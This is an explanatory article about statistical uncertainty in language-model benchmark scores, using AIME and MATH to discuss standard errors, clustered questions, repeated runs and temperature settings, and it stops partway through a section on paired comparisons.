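# Uncertainty in language model benchmark scores: sampling error, contamination and statistical alternatives

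## What a benchmark score is, with AIME and MATH as examples

A benchmark is a set of questions and a procedure for grading the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually report a model's result on each benchmark as a single percentage. AI companies publish tables of these scores when they release a model, and academic researchers rely on them to decide whether a new training method works.

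Each percentage is an estimate. It would have been somewhat different with other questions of the same sort or a second attempt at the same questions, and readers of the tables usually cannot tell how different. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to report with the score. Two mathematics tests, the tiny AIME and the fairly large MATH, come up constantly in this debate.

### The tests

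AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it as a three-hour paper of 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. There have been two papers a year, AIME I and an alternate-date AIME II, and a student may sit only one. People who evaluate models use both, which makes 30 questions a year. Students must qualify for the AIME, yet they averaged only 6.26 and 6.55 out of 15 on the two papers of 2026.

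Integer answers are easy to grade by computer, and a blind guess among a thousand possibilities almost never succeeds, unlike a guess on a multiple-choice test. The contest also produces new questions every year, so an evaluator can test a model on problems written after the model was trained. That supply may soon shrink, because the association announced in August 2026 that the 2027 exam will have no alternate date. This would leave 15 new questions a year if all students sit the same paper.

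MATH is much bigger than AIME, with 12,500 problems. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected them from American high-school contests, including AIME, and set aside 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty (an AIME problem is typically level 5), and each comes with a worked solution. In 2021, language models answered only 3.0% to 6.9% of the test problems correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to reach 40% through size alone.

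Most papers that report a MATH score today use only 500 of the 5,000 test problems, a standard subset called MATH-500. The subset exists because OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved the other 4,500 into its training set to have more problems to train on. The paper picked the 500 uniformly at random and checked that their mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembled that of the full test.

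Because the problems in MATH-500 were chosen at random, a score on them estimates the score on all 5,000 problems, just as a poll of 500 voters estimates the opinion of a town. AIME's 30 questions were not drawn at random from a larger set, so any larger pool they represent is hypothetical.

### From a question to a percentage

Take the first question of AIME I in 2003. Given that ((3!)!)!/3! = k · n!, where k and n are positive integers and n is as large as possible, find k + n. (Since 3! is 6 and 6! is 720, the left side is 720!/6. That equals 120 × 719!, and the answer is 839.)

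An evaluator sends this text to the model, usually with an instruction on how to mark the final answer. The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Many evaluators also exclude very unlikely tokens with a setting called top-p. A top-p of 0.99 keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%.

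A random-number generator makes the draws, starting from a number called the random seed. With a different seed, the model may reason differently and reach a different answer. A strong model will answer 839 to the factorial question practically every time. On a harder question, it might answer correctly in 70 out of 100 attempts, which gives it a solve rate of 0.7 on that question. It can therefore be misleading to ask whether a model "can" solve a given question, because near the limit of its ability it has only some probability of solving it.

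Evaluators choose these settings differently. The Reflection Team used temperature 1, top-p 0.99 and a limit of 256K tokens per reply to track the progress of its model Beam during training (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The team that runs MathArena, a public evaluation platform for mathematics at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, uses the settings each model's provider recommends and allows the longest reply the provider permits (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). They also try to reproduce the provider's published scores before releasing theirs, because small errors in the set-up can make a model look weaker than it is.

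Next, a program has to find the answer in the reply. In MATH, the final answer conventionally goes in a box, and the grader compares the box's contents with the reference answer, ignoring spaces and treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. AIME's integers are simpler to compare, but a model can still lose the point by putting a correct answer in the wrong place or format. To guard against this, MathArena asks the model to restate its answer when the parser hits a formatting error. It also uses a second language model to judge every answer, and a person reviews the cases where the judge and parser give different results, which are fewer than 1% of the total.

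Each answer counts 1 if right and 0 if wrong. One pass through all the questions is a run, and its score is the share of right answers. Since another run would give a slightly different score, careful evaluators do several and average them. This average is called pass@1, the average accuracy when the model gets a single attempt at each question. MathArena does four runs of the 30 AIME 2026 questions, so its score is the average of 120 graded answers, each worth 0.83 of a percentage point.

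The number after "pass@" is worth checking in any table because a higher number can raise the score a lot. Under pass@4, a model earns the point if any of four attempts is right. A model with a solve rate of 0.8 on every question would score 80% at pass@1 and 99.8% at pass@4.

### Two kinds of noise

A score can be off for two separate reasons. The first is question noise, which comes from the particular questions on the test, since this year's geometry problems may suit a model better than last year's would have. The second is run noise, which comes from the random draws made while the model is answering.

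Two imaginary models show the difference between run noise and question noise. Model A always solves the same 24 of the 30 AIME questions and always fails the other six. Model B has a solve rate of 0.8 on every question. Both average 80%. Model A has no run noise, so it scores 80% on every run, but it might solve 20 questions or 28 on next year's paper. Model B's score varies from run to run by about two questions in either direction, and averaging many runs smooths out that variation. Real models lie in between, with some questions they always solve, some they never solve and some they solve only sometimes. More runs reduce run noise, but only more questions can reduce question noise.

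### The standard error

For right-or-wrong answers the arithmetic of noise is short. Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen question correctly with probability p. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p:

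standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true p is unknown, so in practice one puts the observed score in its place. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the usual 95% confidence interval. For a model that scored 80% in a single run:

| Test | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 7.3 points | 65.7% to 94.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |
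| MATH, full test set | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 78.9% to 81.1% |

The interval is plus or minus about 14 points on AIME, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 1.1 on the full MATH test. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the width takes four times as many questions.

For a single run, the formula covers both kinds of noise and gives the same answer for model A and model B. The formula also applies to people. For a human comparison on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students. One student, who did not like mathematics, got 8 right. They reported this as 40%, but with 20 questions the interval runs from about 19% to 61%.

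With several runs, it is less obvious what n should be. MathArena uses the number of answers, 120 for AIME, rather than the 30 questions, which at a score of 80% shrinks the interval from 14 points either side to about 7. Model A's second, third and fourth runs repeat the first exactly, so they add no information about how it would do on other questions, and an interval of 7 points is too narrow for estimating that. If the score is only meant to give model A's average on these 30 questions, 7 points is too wide, since one run already gives the exact figure. The right interval depends on what the score is supposed to estimate, and much of the disagreement among statisticians is about that choice.

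### How to read an interval

The 95% describes how often the method works. If we repeatedly drew a fresh set of 30 questions, ran the model on each set and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true average. We can't tell from a single interval whether it is one of them.

The interval is too narrow to use as a forecast of the next score, because that score will have noise of its own. On a second test of the same size and difficulty, the score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

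The interval also accounts only for sampling error. A wrong answer key, a parser that misses correct answers or a badly chosen token limit can shift a score by several points without widening the interval.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can raise a score above what the model would get on unseen questions, and more runs or a wider confidence interval won't correct for it. MATH has had this problem for years. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* says that some of the test problems, which people discuss online, were likely in the company's training data.

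### Where scores stand

The best models now get almost every AIME problem right. In May 2026 the MathArena team reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released that April, scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, a similar contest run by Harvard and MIT students. They called such contests saturated, meaning that the top models score so close to 100% that the results no longer separate them. A few weeks later, Doroshenko (2026) noted in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had overtaken GPT-5.4 at the top of MathArena's AIME 2026 table, with 100% to 99.17%, a difference of one out of 120 graded answers.

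GPT-5.5 scored about two points lower on AIME than the older GPT-5.4. But on MathArena's final-answer contests taken together, which include much harder problems, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.3%. Hardly anyone would conclude from the AIME scores that GPT-5.5 is worse at mathematics.

These three AIME scores range from GPT-5.5's 97% to Claude Opus 4.8's 100%, a spread of about 3 points. One question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 points, so the spread is less than one question. The standard formula for a confidence interval is not much help for scores this high either. For 97% on 30 questions, it gives an interval from 91% to 103%, and for a perfect score it gives a margin of error of zero.

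The MathArena team now considers AIME and MATH useful mainly for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods, and researchers use them this way. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tests a technique for drawing better answers from an existing model on MATH-500 and the 30 questions of AIME 2026. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), which tries to bring the performance of small models closer to that of frontier models, uses MATH-500 and the pooled 60 questions of AIME 2024 and 2025. Pooling reduces sampling error, but the error is largest for models that score near 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. A small model that scores 50% in one run has an interval of about 18 points either side on 30 questions and about 13 on 60.

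## The case for plain scores and rankings

Most researchers publish a single-run score as a bare percentage, although adding an uncertainty interval takes one line of arithmetic. Readers then treat the model with the highest percentage as the best. Statisticians have many objections to this practice, but it also has a serious defence, because much of the progress in machine learning came from ranking models on shared tests, with little help from statistical theory.

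### How often researchers report uncertainty

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) screened 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these papers with a common questionnaire. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately in their answers. It also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

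*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) examined only 24 benchmarks, but gave priority to ones in common use. It found that 14 of them (58%) neither ran the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. That is well below the 84% without statistics in the larger survey, though part of the difference may come from *BetterBench*'s looser criterion, which a benchmark could meet just by repeating its runs. The 24 benchmarks averaged 5.62 points out of 15 for reporting significance, on a scale that gives 5 points for mentioning a practice without following it.

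*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the use of statistical validation in papers evaluating language models fell from 32.6% to 28.0%. The figures come from *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) and cover only preprints on text generation from 2022 to 2024. Work in that field mostly judges the quality of prose rather than counting right answers. Garces Arias and colleagues do not explain how they selected or classified the papers, so a fall of less than five percentage points is weak evidence of a trend.

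AI companies mostly publish plain scores too. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations*, a post from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, reported in March 2025 that system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested new models, generally still lacked intervals. Launch announcements usually give plain scores as well. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the new model at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

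*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes about the 16% figure that a difference can be real even without a significance test. But without one, readers have to work out for themselves which differences are reliable.

### Why the intervals are missing

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the proposed techniques, concludes that the tools already exist and that researchers have adopted them unevenly. Ignorance of the methods therefore can't be the only reason researchers report plain scores.

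The most direct testimony comes from a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The newsletter Asimov's Addendum had asked Gelman why evaluations of language models omit uncertainty. Gelman replied that he didn't know enough about the field to say, and put the question to his readers. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, answered that it was a mix of "bad historical convention and laziness" and the wish to write for a worldwide audience. Sanders added that OpenAI does measure error bars internally, so at least one leading lab computes intervals that its readers often don't see. This is one employee's comment, quoted in the newsletter, and it may not hold for other companies.

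Sanders also raised the problem of what to count as the sample size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, an evaluator might have three topics, 150 questions, ten answers to each question and one trained model. For a score of 80%, the standard formula gives a margin of about 2 points either side if the sample is the 1,500 answers, and 6.4 points if it is the 150 questions. Three topics are too few for a useful interval, and one trained model cannot show how much the score would change if the company trained it again. Gelman's general advice, to rerun a model from different starting points, gives only a rough lower bound on the uncertainty. Gelman thinks going further requires a statistical model of how the data came about, and statisticians disagree about which one suits a benchmark.

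Cost is another documented reason, at least for not repeating runs. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues write that the research group Epoch AI often runs each model 8 to 16 times, which smaller teams may be unable to afford. To measure the benefit of repetition, they ran eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish and with two styles of prompt. The average standard error fell from 2.88 points with one run to 2.73 with three, so tripling the cost narrowed the intervals by about 5%. However, the basic interval for a single run needs only the score and the number of questions, so cost doesn't explain why a team would report a score without a margin of error.

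The remaining explanations are closer to conjecture. One is that authors have little to gain from reporting intervals. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method is justified largely by beating the best previous result on a benchmark. Suppose a method scores 81.0% and its rival 80.2%. Results tables usually put the highest number in bold, so the author can show a win, but an interval of several points would put that win in doubt. A European Commission review, summarised in *EvalSafetyGap*, lists misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, but that category is broad and doesn't establish that anyone left out an interval on purpose.

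Outsiders may also lack the data for a better analysis. A paired comparison needs both models' results on each question, which a table of total scores doesn't contain. Regenerating those results can be laborious. Reuel and colleagues found that 17 of the 24 benchmarks they assessed had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results.

### The defence: same test, large gaps, stable order

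A defender of plain scores can point out that all the models take the same test. If this year's AIME has an unusually hard geometry problem, most models lose the point and the gaps between them hardly change. An interval around each score includes the luck of which questions came up, but much of that luck is common to all the models, so the intervals of two models can overlap even when one is reliably better than the other.

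Many gaps are also too large to need a significance test. If two models each score about 80% in a single run and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A gap of 1.96 standard errors meets the usual standard for significance. This threshold is about 20 percentage points on AIME, 5 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on the full MATH test. The true thresholds are usually lower because models tend to miss the same questions.

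By this standard, much of the progress is obvious from the scores alone. The best language model scored 6.9% on MATH in 2021, so a model that scores 80% is clearly better. In the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, an eight-layer neural network "trounced" the other algorithms, in the words of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and set off the deep learning boom. GPT-6 Astra's gain of 6.9 points on OSWorld 2.0 is less clear, because the threshold would be about 13 points with 100 right-or-wrong tasks and 6.4 with 400.

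The three-run experiment fits this picture. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues compared 12 rankings from single runs with the rankings from all three runs together, and in 10 of the 12 at least one pair of models had swapped places. Yet none of their verdicts on which differences were significant changed between one run and three. Grok-4 came first overall with 79.7%, o3-mini second with 77.5% and Claude Opus 4 third with 63.8%. They could not separate the first two statistically, while the third was far behind. Accuracy moved by only 2 or 3 points between runs, which is enough to reorder close neighbours but not to close a gap of 14 points. (The experiment can't tell us how stable a three-run ranking is, because it used that ranking as the truth.)

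The most developed version of the defence concerns the order of models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that shares its title with Hardt's book (2025). Hardt accepts the standard complaints, including that researchers tune their models to the tests and that results don't transfer to the real world, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, the test questions should have been kept locked away. Researchers instead put them on the internet and competed over them for years, which in theory should have made the results worthless.

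Hardt argues that model rankings replicate across datasets even though scores do not. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet is far bigger and harder, yet popular models come out in largely the same order on both. The order on ImageNet also transfers well to many other datasets. To test this further, researchers built ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet's size but making the dataset as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt's essay concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

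If rankings carry over to new datasets better than scores do, a precise interval around a score of 76% is less useful than it looks, because the score would be different on another dataset. But the evidence is strongest for models whose scores are far apart. The main ImageNet designs appeared over nearly a decade of rapid improvement, so many of the gaps between them were presumably large. Even if two datasets agree on the overall order of these models, two adjacent models could still swap places.

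### Why language models are a harder case

Hardt extends the argument to today's language models only with changes. The ImageNet-era models all learned from the same training images, whereas each language model learns from its developer's own mixture of web text and other data, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam, and proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test so that all are equally prepared. This takes more work than the usual way of running AIME or MATH, which is to ask each model the questions without extra training.

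Another difficulty arises when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking. Hardt treats this as an election in which each task votes on the models, and elections have well-known paradoxes. Take a leaderboard that sorts models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weaker models, C and D:

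| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and says that the stability of the ImageNet era does not carry over to these benchmarks.

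Averaging the raw scores instead of the ranks removes this paradox, but the order still depends on which tasks go into the average. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives an example from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks. Updating an index can also change the order. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in fourth place in October 2026. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that it lost that place about a week later, when the index changed.

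Comparing plain scores requires that all models take the same test, and often they do not. MathArena tests every model itself, but the tables that companies publish at launch may combine results from different set-ups. In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models within days of each other. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that on the published numbers Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie did not accept this ranking outright, because such scores often come with very little information about the prompts, tools or sampling strategy. When the set-ups differ, even a large gap in scores may have little to do with the models.

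### Close scores at the top

The case for plain rankings is weakest among the few best models, where people care most about the order. If two models have a 92% and a 90% chance of solving each question, the better one scores higher in only about half of single runs of 30 questions. It ties in 18% and scores lower in 31%. With 500 questions, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order falls to about 12%, which is still too high to declare a winner. More runs would help to rank these two models, whose scores vary only through run noise, but real models also have question noise, which more runs don't reduce.

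A ranking doesn't show how far apart two models are, so first and second place look the same whether the gap is 20 points or 0.2. At the top of MathArena's AIME 2026 table, a single graded answer out of 120 separated Claude Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.4. A leaderboard could avoid overstating such results by listing the two models as tied, but it would need a statistical test, or a cruder substitute for one, to decide consistently which gaps are too small to count.

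Evaluators can drop a test once it is saturated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists AIME 2025 and MATH-500 as legacy evaluations. A harder test spreads out the models' scores again, which makes plain scores easier to read until newer models saturate it too.

### Benchmark order and real work

Even if we knew the exact order of models on a benchmark, without any noise, it might not tell us which model to use. Epoch AI has tested this by giving models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee. Two of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's own index, but on the real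 tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

A more precise index would not have revealed this gap, because two models can tie exactly on one set of tasks and be far apart on another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round of these tests, gives several reasons why benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them, much as schools teach to the SAT. A test's content can also be narrow in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME problems use numbers chosen so that students can handle them without a calculator, so an AIME score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

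The Epoch result is therefore evidence against the claim that order is what matters, at least when the order comes from a general index and the reader has a specific job in mind. It doesn't support error bars as such, because intervals on the index scores would only have confirmed the tie.

The 17-point gap is also a difference in plain scores, and its statistical significance depends on the number of tasks. If each task were graded only as right or wrong and the two models' errors were unrelated, the gap would need about 50 tasks to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Epoch's grading gives partial credit, which tends to make scores less variable, so fewer tasks would be enough.

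Another test of professional work puts the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they called it bad at software engineering. Both rankings may be correct for their own tasks, since designing chips and running a research group require different skills.

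## The case for treating questions as a sample

Someone who compares two models on AIME usually wants to know which is better at competition mathematics, so the 30 questions matter as a sample of such problems. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, who works at Anthropic, worked out the consequences of treating questions this way, using formulas long standard in other sciences. Later papers on benchmark noise mostly build on this framework or dispute it.

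### The larger pool of questions

Miller assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen pool of possible questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language post about Miller's paper, calls this pool the "question universe". The estimand, the quantity a score is meant to estimate, is the model's average over the whole pool, written μ. This is useful in practice because a conclusion about μ should still hold for a new test with the same mix of difficulty.

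Miller then splits the score on each question into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's score on question i, and xᵢ is the average score it would get if asked that question infinitely many times. For right-or-wrong grading, xᵢ is the model's solve rate on the question. The difference between the two, εᵢ = sᵢ − xᵢ, is due to chance. If the solve rate is 0.7, εᵢ is 0.3 when the answer is right and −0.7 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

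Dobriban (2025), in the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, describes Miller's methods as standard but adds that this signal-plus-noise model may need relaxing. For right-or-wrong answers, the split into signal and noise can hardly fail, since xᵢ is defined as the average of sᵢ. The main objection to the framework is that its assumption of randomly drawn questions can fail, as it does for AIME. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call Miller's target "generalized accuracy" to distinguish it from accuracy on the fixed set of questions.

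### Splitting the variance

Because the two parts of a score are uncorrelated, their variances add up. For a test of n independent questions, with one answer to each:

variance of the average score = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / n

Question noise comes from Var(x), which measures how much the solve rate differs from question to question. Run noise comes from E[σ²], the variance in a question's score from run to run, averaged over the questions.

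The two imaginary models both average 80% on AIME. Model A gets the same result on a given question in every run, so its Var(x) is 0.16 and its E[σ²] is 0. Model B has an 80% solve rate on every question, so its Var(x) is 0 and its E[σ²] is 0.16. The two terms add up to 0.16, or p(1 − p), for both models, so the simple formula gives them the same standard error after a single run.

Miller's general formula for the standard error uses the scores themselves, with s̄ for their average:

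standard error = √( [ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) ] / n )

The inner fraction estimates the variance of one question's score. When every score is 0 or 1, the whole formula gives almost the same result as the simple one, √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ). The results can differ much more when questions can earn partial credit. If a model earned half a point on every question, its scores would have no variance, yet the simple formula would give the same standard error as if it had got half the questions right and half wrong. Miller found this mistake in the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the simple formula to fractional scores and so reported some confidence intervals that were too wide.

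### When questions come in groups

Many tests violate the assumption that questions are independent. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it, so the test contains less information than 9,622 unrelated questions would.

To allow for this, Miller adds a term to the squared standard error:

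clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, and c runs over the groups, or clusters, of questions. For every pair of questions i and j in a cluster, the formula multiplies the differences between their scores and the overall average. If a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error. If a cluster consists of ten questions that always get the same score, they count as a single question.

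Miller computed both versions from Anthropic models' results on three tests. We calculated the last column, which shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
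| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, another reading test, but its score is much less precise. MGSM has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, and a model that can solve a problem in German can often solve it in French too.

When planning a test with m questions in each cluster, one can estimate that clustering will multiply the variance of the score by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance in question results that lies between clusters rather than within them. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well the formula works on real results from several benchmarks, including GSM-Symbolic, which turns each grade-school problem into a template and generates many variants from it.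 Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems and then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

Ordinary confidence intervals stayed at about ±7 points despite this difference, and on the 10-template tests they contained the true average only 51% of the time instead of 95%.

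The penalty depends heavily on what the questions share. In GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so a second variant of the same template added little information. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically only 0.03 to 0.04. But even a small ρ matters when the clusters are big. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects give as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

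Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tried a common alternative to Miller's formula, which redraws whole clusters from the data many times and measures how much the average varies. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, since there is no way to measure how much projects differ from a single project. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly worked much better, and those intervals contained the true average between 93% and 98% of the time on the concentrated tests.

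It isn't always obvious which groups of questions should count as clusters. Anthropic advises using whatever unit was drawn at random, such as the passage. Qiu shows why this matters with MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and level. Ordinary intervals had only 58% coverage when Qiu built tests by drawing whole combinations at random, but 99% when every test had the same mix of subjects and levels. OpenAI drew the real MATH-500 one problem at a time, so there is no reason to treat its subjects as clusters.

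### Several answers to each question

When an evaluator averages K answers to each question, the variance of the luck becomes K times smaller, while the differences between questions stay as they were:

variance of the average score = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

Miller illustrates this with a model whose solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For this model Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so run noise makes up two thirds of the variance. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. More answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the question noise remains. We calculate that on 30 questions the standard error would be 9.1 points with one answer per question, 6.5 with four and 5.3 with an unlimited number.

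The right way to compute the standard error is to average the K answers to each question and then apply the general formula to the n averages. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as though each were a new question. MathArena pools them to compute its intervals for AIME. For the model in Miller's illustration, pooling would give a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 6.5.

For model A, each question's average over four runs is still 0 or 1, and the standard error stays at about 7 points. For model B, the averages are closer together, and the standard error falls below 4 points. The method accounts for this difference without anyone having to know in advance which kind of model it is.

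Treating the answers to one question as a cluster gives practically the same result. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles repeated answers this way.

Miller's rule is to increase K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x). If unused questions are available, adding them is better than sampling more answers to the old ones, because a new question reduces both kinds of noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gives the same advice for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Evaluators can't add questions on AIME once they have used all 30.

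Evaluators can also collect more answers on some tasks than on others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose splitting a fixed number of answers between new tasks and repeats, and using disagreements between repeats to bound the error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, this method gave narrower intervals on average than random sampling with the same 1,100 answers per configuration, for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

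An evaluator can remove run noise from some tests without repeated runs. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and the evaluator can see the probability of each letter, the probability of the correct letter can serve as the score. A question with a solve rate of 0.7 then always scores 0.7. This doesn't work for AIME, because models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and the probability of the final number depends on that reasoning.

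### Why lowering the temperature is no remedy

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to reduce the run noise caused by random draws, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

Suppose a model answers a test of true-or-false questions in one token each, and its solve rates at temperature 1 are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every solve rate above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. This removes the run noise but raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4.

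Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 doesn't reduce the total variance when the evaluator samples one answer per question, because the variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. With many answers per question, it leaves the variance higher. Averaging the answers at temperature 1 would bring the variance down towards 1/12, but at temperature 0 every repeat is the same, so the variance stays at 1/4.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the solve rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so three quarters of them are above one half (the paper misprints this share as 1/4). At temperature 0, the average score rises from 67% to 75%, and Var(x) increases fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

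Real models can behave like these toy examples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models at two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Run noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, justifies its use of temperature 0 by noting that it greatly reduces the variation between runs, though not to zero. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of how the model would do on other questions. Some reasoning models also do not accept a temperature of 0.

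### Comparing two models question by question

The defence of plain rankings relied on the point that models tested on the same questions share the luck of an easy or hard set. A paired comparison accounts for this shared luck by calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question.

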